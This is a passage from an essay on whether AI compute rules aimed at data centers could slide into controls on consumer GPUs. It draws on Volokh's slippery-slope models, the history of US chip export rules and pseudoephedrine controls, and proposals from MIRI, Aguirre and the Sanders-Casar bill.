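Groups 5 and 6 supply 40 percent of the vote for the device rule, so group 2 has to supply at least 15. The 40 percent is the least believable part of the model when it is applied to AI, because it means two in five voters would want to control home computers before the country had tried anything milder. Even MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, questions whether governments could monitor consumer computers and calls doing so "certainly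 not morally desirable". If only 10 percent of voters favored device control from the start, group 2 would have to be 45 percent of the electorate.

But the model also leaves out that a data-center rule gets weaker as home hardware and training methods improve, which makes the slope steeper for AI. A lightly enforced marijuana ban, by contrast, may work about as well in its tenth year as in its first. Group 4 prefers the data-center rule only while it works, so once it fails, these voters would also switch sides, and the device rule would have 70 percent support.

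A ban can also change who does the banned activity. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that when a country bans marijuana, the most law-abiding dealers quit and criminals replace them, so voters have less sympathy for the typical dealer. If the law told hobbyists to stop training certain models at home, most would probably stop, and the rest would look suspicious. But flouting a ban doesn't always lead to harsher enforcement. Many Americans eventually supported repealing Prohibition because people violated it so flagrantly.

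Whether enforcement spreads to consumer GPUs also depends on who breaks the rule. If a company hides a training run in a warehouse, the obvious response is to inspect more warehouses. A demand to control gaming cards would make sense only if people were using them to evade the rule, which they can't do on any significant scale until the cards are capable of the forbidden training.

### When the first system pays for the second

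Volokh also describes a cost-lowering slippery slope, which needs no evasion. Suppose a city is considering street cameras. Twenty percent of voters want none, 20 percent want cameras whose recordings the police soon erase, and 60 percent want cameras with face recognition and a permanent archive. Three in ten of those who want cameras think they cost too much. The basic version gets

0.7 × (20 + 60) = 56 percent

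and passes. The full version would have received only 42 percent at that point. Once the cameras are up, adding face recognition costs little, the objection to the price disappears, and the full version passes with 60 percent.

Gun registration could similarly make confiscation easier. Without a register, a government that wanted to confiscate guns would have to search every home, which would be expensive, unpopular and, in America, unconstitutional. A register shows the police where to look and may give a judge enough reason to issue a warrant. Confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but Volokh cautions that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it.

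Volokh advises people to ask what information, tools, experience and legal power a new rule would give the government. A data-center rule would provide little information that could be used against gamers, since a register of large clusters lists companies and buildings. Sales records could reveal more. According to Astral Codex Ten, the American chip rules of January 2026 require chipmakers to identify their customers, prove that those customers identify their own customers, and certify how well that second group guards the chips. The essay presents this as evidence that such rules can be introduced without anyone noticing or minding. Someone who worries about the cost-lowering slope could find that alarming, because a later government would already have a system for tracking chips through several owners.

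The tools are a more serious concern, because a control built into data-center chips could spread to gaming chips. Nvidia makes both and could put the same circuit in each. A sensor on a data center's power cables or an inspector at the gate can't be used to watch a gamer. MIRI's researchers want to develop tamper-resistant controls on chips, and Plan A eventually calls for a remote off switch. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building superhuman AI, proposes chips that stop working unless an outside "governor" keeps renewing their permission. Aguirre points out that most modern phones already contain related security circuits. Some of the work of extending such controls to consumers has therefore already been done without any AI rule.

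### From chemical traders to the pharmacy counter

The American controls on pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that can be made into methamphetamine, did move from suppliers to buyers. The Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988 made companies that traded it in bulk keep records and report suspicious orders, but exempted finished medicines, so illegal laboratories started buying tablets. Congress extended the controls to tablets of ephedrine, a closely related drug, in 1993 and to pseudoephedrine tablets in 1996. It tightened the limits on retail sales in 2000.

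In 2004 Oklahoma moved the tablets behind the pharmacy counter, and dozens of states followed. The federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 applied similar sales rules to the whole country, and they took full effect in September 2006. Buyers have to show photo identification and sign a logbook, which the shop keeps for at least two years. They can buy no more than 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. Many states later connected the logbooks electronically, so a pharmacist can turn away someone who has already reached the limit elsewhere. In less than two decades, the government went from monitoring chemical traders to requiring shops to record the name of almost anyone who bought the tablets for a cold.

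Action against suppliers had large but temporary effects. In May 1995 the Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that had supplied more than half of the country's methamphetamine ingredients. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found in *The War on Drugs* (2009) that the price of methamphetamine rose from $30 to $100 a gram and its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions in California fell by half. But the price returned to its earlier level within four months, and purity and admissions had nearly returned to theirs within 18 months.

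The controls on buyers reduced the number of laboratories more than they reduced drug use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2013 that laboratory incidents had fallen from about 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007. By 2010 there were more than 15,000 again, because people had switched to a method that worked in small batches and were sending groups of buyers from pharmacy to pharmacy. Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg (2014) compared states that had introduced controls at different times. They estimated that the controls cut the number of laboratories by 36 percent but found no detectable effect on how much methamphetamine people used. Large producers in Mexico could supply the difference. Fewer home laboratories still meant fewer fires and fewer children living among toxic chemicals.

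This history fits the enforcement-need slope well, since each new rule closed a gap that traffickers had found in the last one. But it doesn't prove that the 1988 law led to the logbooks, because methamphetamine use was spreading and Congress might have regulated pharmacies anyway.

A home methamphetamine lab could run on a few packets of pseudoephedrine tablets, so small purchases mattered from the beginning, whereas a training run the size of Grok 4's needs tens of thousands of chips. If AI follows the same pattern, the pressure to record individual buyers will come when a few consumer GPUs are enough to do harm. Even then, enforcement may stop short of people's homes. Pharmacies record who buys cold medicine, but the police don't routinely search the buyers' homes. Oregon even relaxed its rules, dropping in 2022 the prescription requirement for pseudoephedrine that it had introduced in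 2006.

### The gaming card that crossed the line

A rule meant for data-center chips has already affected a gaming card once. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that both computed very fast and exchanged data with other chips very fast. Nvidia then designed data-center chips with slower connections that it could still sell there. In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed this loophole by dropping the test of connection speed. Gaming cards had been outside the rule because their connections were slow, so many of them now needed an exemption.

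The new rule scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. It exempts chips that nobody designed or marketed for data centers, but only if they score below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the fastest gaming card of the time, does about 660 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score was

660 × 8 ≈ 5,300.

An H100 scores about 15,800. The rule offered exporters an exception for gaming chips above the limit if they notified the government first, but Nvidia stopped selling the RTX 4090 in China. That December it released a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with 11 percent fewer processing cores and a score just below the limit.

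Within a year the rule had spread to a consumer product, largely for the reason the enforcement-need slope predicts. But enforcement had not spread to consumers. The Commerce Department still dealt with exporters, Americans could buy the card without showing identification, and nobody inspected gamers' computers. RTX 4090s also still reached China, where workshops rebuilt them to fit into servers.

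Later rules did not extend the controls to more consumer GPUs. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule would have extended chip licensing to much of the world, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. The January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case approval for chips that score below 21,000, about four times the RTX 4090's score. But the old limit of 4,800 still determines which gaming cards need a license or an exception, and each generation of cards is faster than the last. Nvidia also had to make a restricted version of the RTX 5090 for China. Any law that borrows this classification, as the Chip Security Act did when introduced, will cover more gaming cards over time without another vote.

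Some proposals would allow the limit to be lowered. Aguirre suggests capping training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP and requiring an outside governor's permission for clusters that can do 10¹⁸ operations a second. Such a cluster would need about 4,800 RTX 5090s running at their 16-bit speed, so the limit wouldn't currently affect gamers. But an international agency could lower the training cap to compensate for better methods. If it also cut the cluster limit to a third of its previous level each year, and gaming cards became 1.4 times faster each year, a single card would reach the limit in about six years.

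Aguirre acknowledges that as hardware gets faster, the rule would cover smaller and smaller clusters, and possibly individual GPUs. He still says the scheme would not need "intrusive, privacy-shattering surveillance", because a handful of large companies could verify compliance and most consumers would be largely unaffected. That is a fair description of the scheme at its starting limits, but it would be much less accurate at the limits the scheme might need six years later. The limits could also change without the legislature's approval, so enforcement could reach consumer hardware more easily than in Volokh's model.

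Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by its capabilities and sets no minimum amount of computation. The definition covers AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, including systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. It also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban applies to individuals as well as companies, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

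The bill also bans systems with "precursor" characteristics. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. If open-weight models have them too, people running those models on home computers would be breaking the law from the day it took effect. Many voters would then see their neighbors openly ignore the law, as in Volokh's model.

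The bill's sponsors seem to have companies in mind. Developers would submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting work and would need its approval before releasing a model to the public. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and argued that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Sanders argued that if AI leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. These are good reasons to regulate developers, but it's unclear from them how the department would treat someone who modifies a downloaded model at home.

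Some critics share many of the sponsors' aims. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban that only the United States adopts. However, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

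### What supporters of data-center rules would do

Under Plan A, Astral Codex Ten explains, governments might respond if production of consumer chips seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. They might cap and trade the chips, redesign them so that they couldn't train AI, or do both. In a cap-and-trade system, the government limits the total and companies buy and sell permits under that limit. Redesigned chips could be exempt from the cap.

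Scott Alexander stresses that nobody would lose a laptop or need a license to buy one. Buyers would pay more, as they would under a tax, until companies had redesigned their chips. Officials could enforce this rule on consumer devices at a few chipmakers, without putting consumers under surveillance. The higher price would still burden people who want a fast computer for something other than AI.

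Keeping enforcement at the factory could be difficult, though. If unrestricted cards became much more valuable than redesigned ones, people would smuggle them, and the government would have a reason to track buyers. The level of production triggers these measures, so they could come too late if better training methods made existing computers more dangerous.

MIRI's researchers would instead stop methods from improving. Their draft treaty restricts research that would help create superintelligence or undermine verification, while trying to leave narrower work, such as self-driving cars, alone. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence gathering. Even 30,000 such researchers would be only about one for every 3,000 computers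 with Nvidia's RTX chips.

Watching researchers affects far fewer people than watching computers, but it intrudes further into each person's work. An inspector at a data center counts chips, while an investigator who suspects a researcher of forbidden work wants to know what that person is thinking about and discussing with colleagues. MIRI's researchers say that verification would aim to use non-invasive methods, which is more plausible for interviews than for intelligence gathering. They admit that a government could abuse the power to track researchers. They reply that, without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, and that narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries would reduce the risk of abuse.

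Ideas are also as easy to copy as weights. One published paper could give everyone a better training method, so the restriction might need to be nearly perfect. Some supporters of a halt think it would be enough for officials to ignore basic computer science and step in only when someone tried to publish a large gain in training efficiency. They compare this to nuclear policy, which lets physicists study lasers but not build a uranium enrichment plant with them. The comparison may be too optimistic, since many more people would want to improve AI in their spare time than want to improve nuclear weapons.

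Other proposals would stop chips from getting faster, which governments could enforce at the few factories that produce advanced chips. This would be simple to supervise but burden every industry that uses computers, and by itself it would not gain much time. With today's methods, one RTX 5090 would take about 380 years to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows how long it would be before a one-year run on a single card could match today's training at that limit.

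| What continues to improve | Time until one card is enough |
|---|---|
| Methods (threefold a year) and cards (1.4-fold a year) | about 4 years |
| Methods only | about 5 years |
| Cards only | about 18 years |
| Neither | never |

On these assumptions, freezing chips gains little more than a year, while freezing methods gains more than 13 years. This supports MIRI's decision to restrict research despite the effect on researchers.

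In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against policies that depend on keeping powerful AI in few hands. They say that as training gets cheaper, monitoring data centers becomes less practical, and governments need increasingly harsh measures to keep the restrictions effective. Meanwhile, malicious users can ignore licensing rules. They also expect such policies to make society more fragile. If most products rely on a few companies' models, one flaw can affect them all, and people who have counted on restricted access may be unprepared when the restrictions fail. They would rather strengthen defenses at the places attackers would target.

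MIRI's researchers reply that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may be too cheap and too hard to defend against. Even where defense is possible, attackers may get capable AI before defenders are ready. If the researchers are right, a restriction that eventually fails could still save many lives by delaying attackers for a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger against a restriction that has to last indefinitely. A government could avoid ever harsher measures by dropping a data-center rule when it stops working, but only if voters and politicians accepted that.

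### Making the first step safer

Someone in group 3, who wants rules for data centers but not for homes, can try to make the second step harder. One way is to build a system that is hard to reuse. In the camera example, Volokh suggests that a government could deliberately buy equipment that doesn't work with face recognition. The equivalent for AI would be to rely on inspectors, network taps and power sensors at data centers instead of controls inside chips. This would make enforcement more expensive and smuggled chips harder to track, but it would leave the government with few tools it could reuse on gaming cards.

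Lawmakers could also exempt consumer chips, but exemptions for consumer products can fail. Congress removed the one for cold medicine in stages after traffickers started using it, and the one for gaming cards had a fixed ceiling that a new card soon passed. An exemption for everything below a certain number of chips would last longer than one based on speed, since people don't buy more graphics cards each year just because the cards improve. But it would still exempt home computers if they became dangerous, so MIRI's researchers, who want adjustable thresholds, would have reason to object.

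A sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it, would change the voting in Volokh's model. Suppose the original law said that any extension to consumer devices would lapse after two years, leaving no AI rule in force, unless 55 percent voted to renew it. Only groups 4, 5 and 6 would prefer the device rule to having no rule, and they have 50 percent of the vote, so renewal would fail. The data-center rule could then pass again with 60 percent. A later legislature could delete the clause, but would have to do it openly.

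Sunset clauses have had mixed results. The federal ban on assault weapons expired on schedule in 2004. The Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but after a short extension, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. The same law also required the pseudoephedrine logbooks, so the deadline for reviewing the existing surveillance powers helped the logbook requirement pass.

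Volokh also considers promises made in advance, as with cameras that photograph drivers at red lights. Some drivers may disguise themselves, and the government may then want to punish the car's owner no matter who was driving. People who oppose punishing owners could agree to the cameras on condition that the law explicitly forbids it. Such a deal would not bind later legislatures, though it might influence them. An AI law could similarly forbid the agency in charge from licensing, tracking or inspecting devices that individuals own. This would protect strongly against an agency that wanted to lower its own thresholds, but only weakly against Congress.

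A constitutional right would be harder to remove. Volokh argues that a limited right to own guns can make gun registration more acceptable, because owners have less reason to fear that confiscation will follow. The Fourth Amendment already stops the American government from searching every home for forbidden hardware, though it would not stop a shop from recording buyers' names. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 goes further and requires a compelling reason for state restrictions on the private ownership or use of computing resources, but it can't restrain the federal government. Volokh also warns that a right can gradually change people's attitudes until they reject even the mild rule it was supposed to make acceptable. A right to compute intended to protect gamers could eventually cover data centers too.
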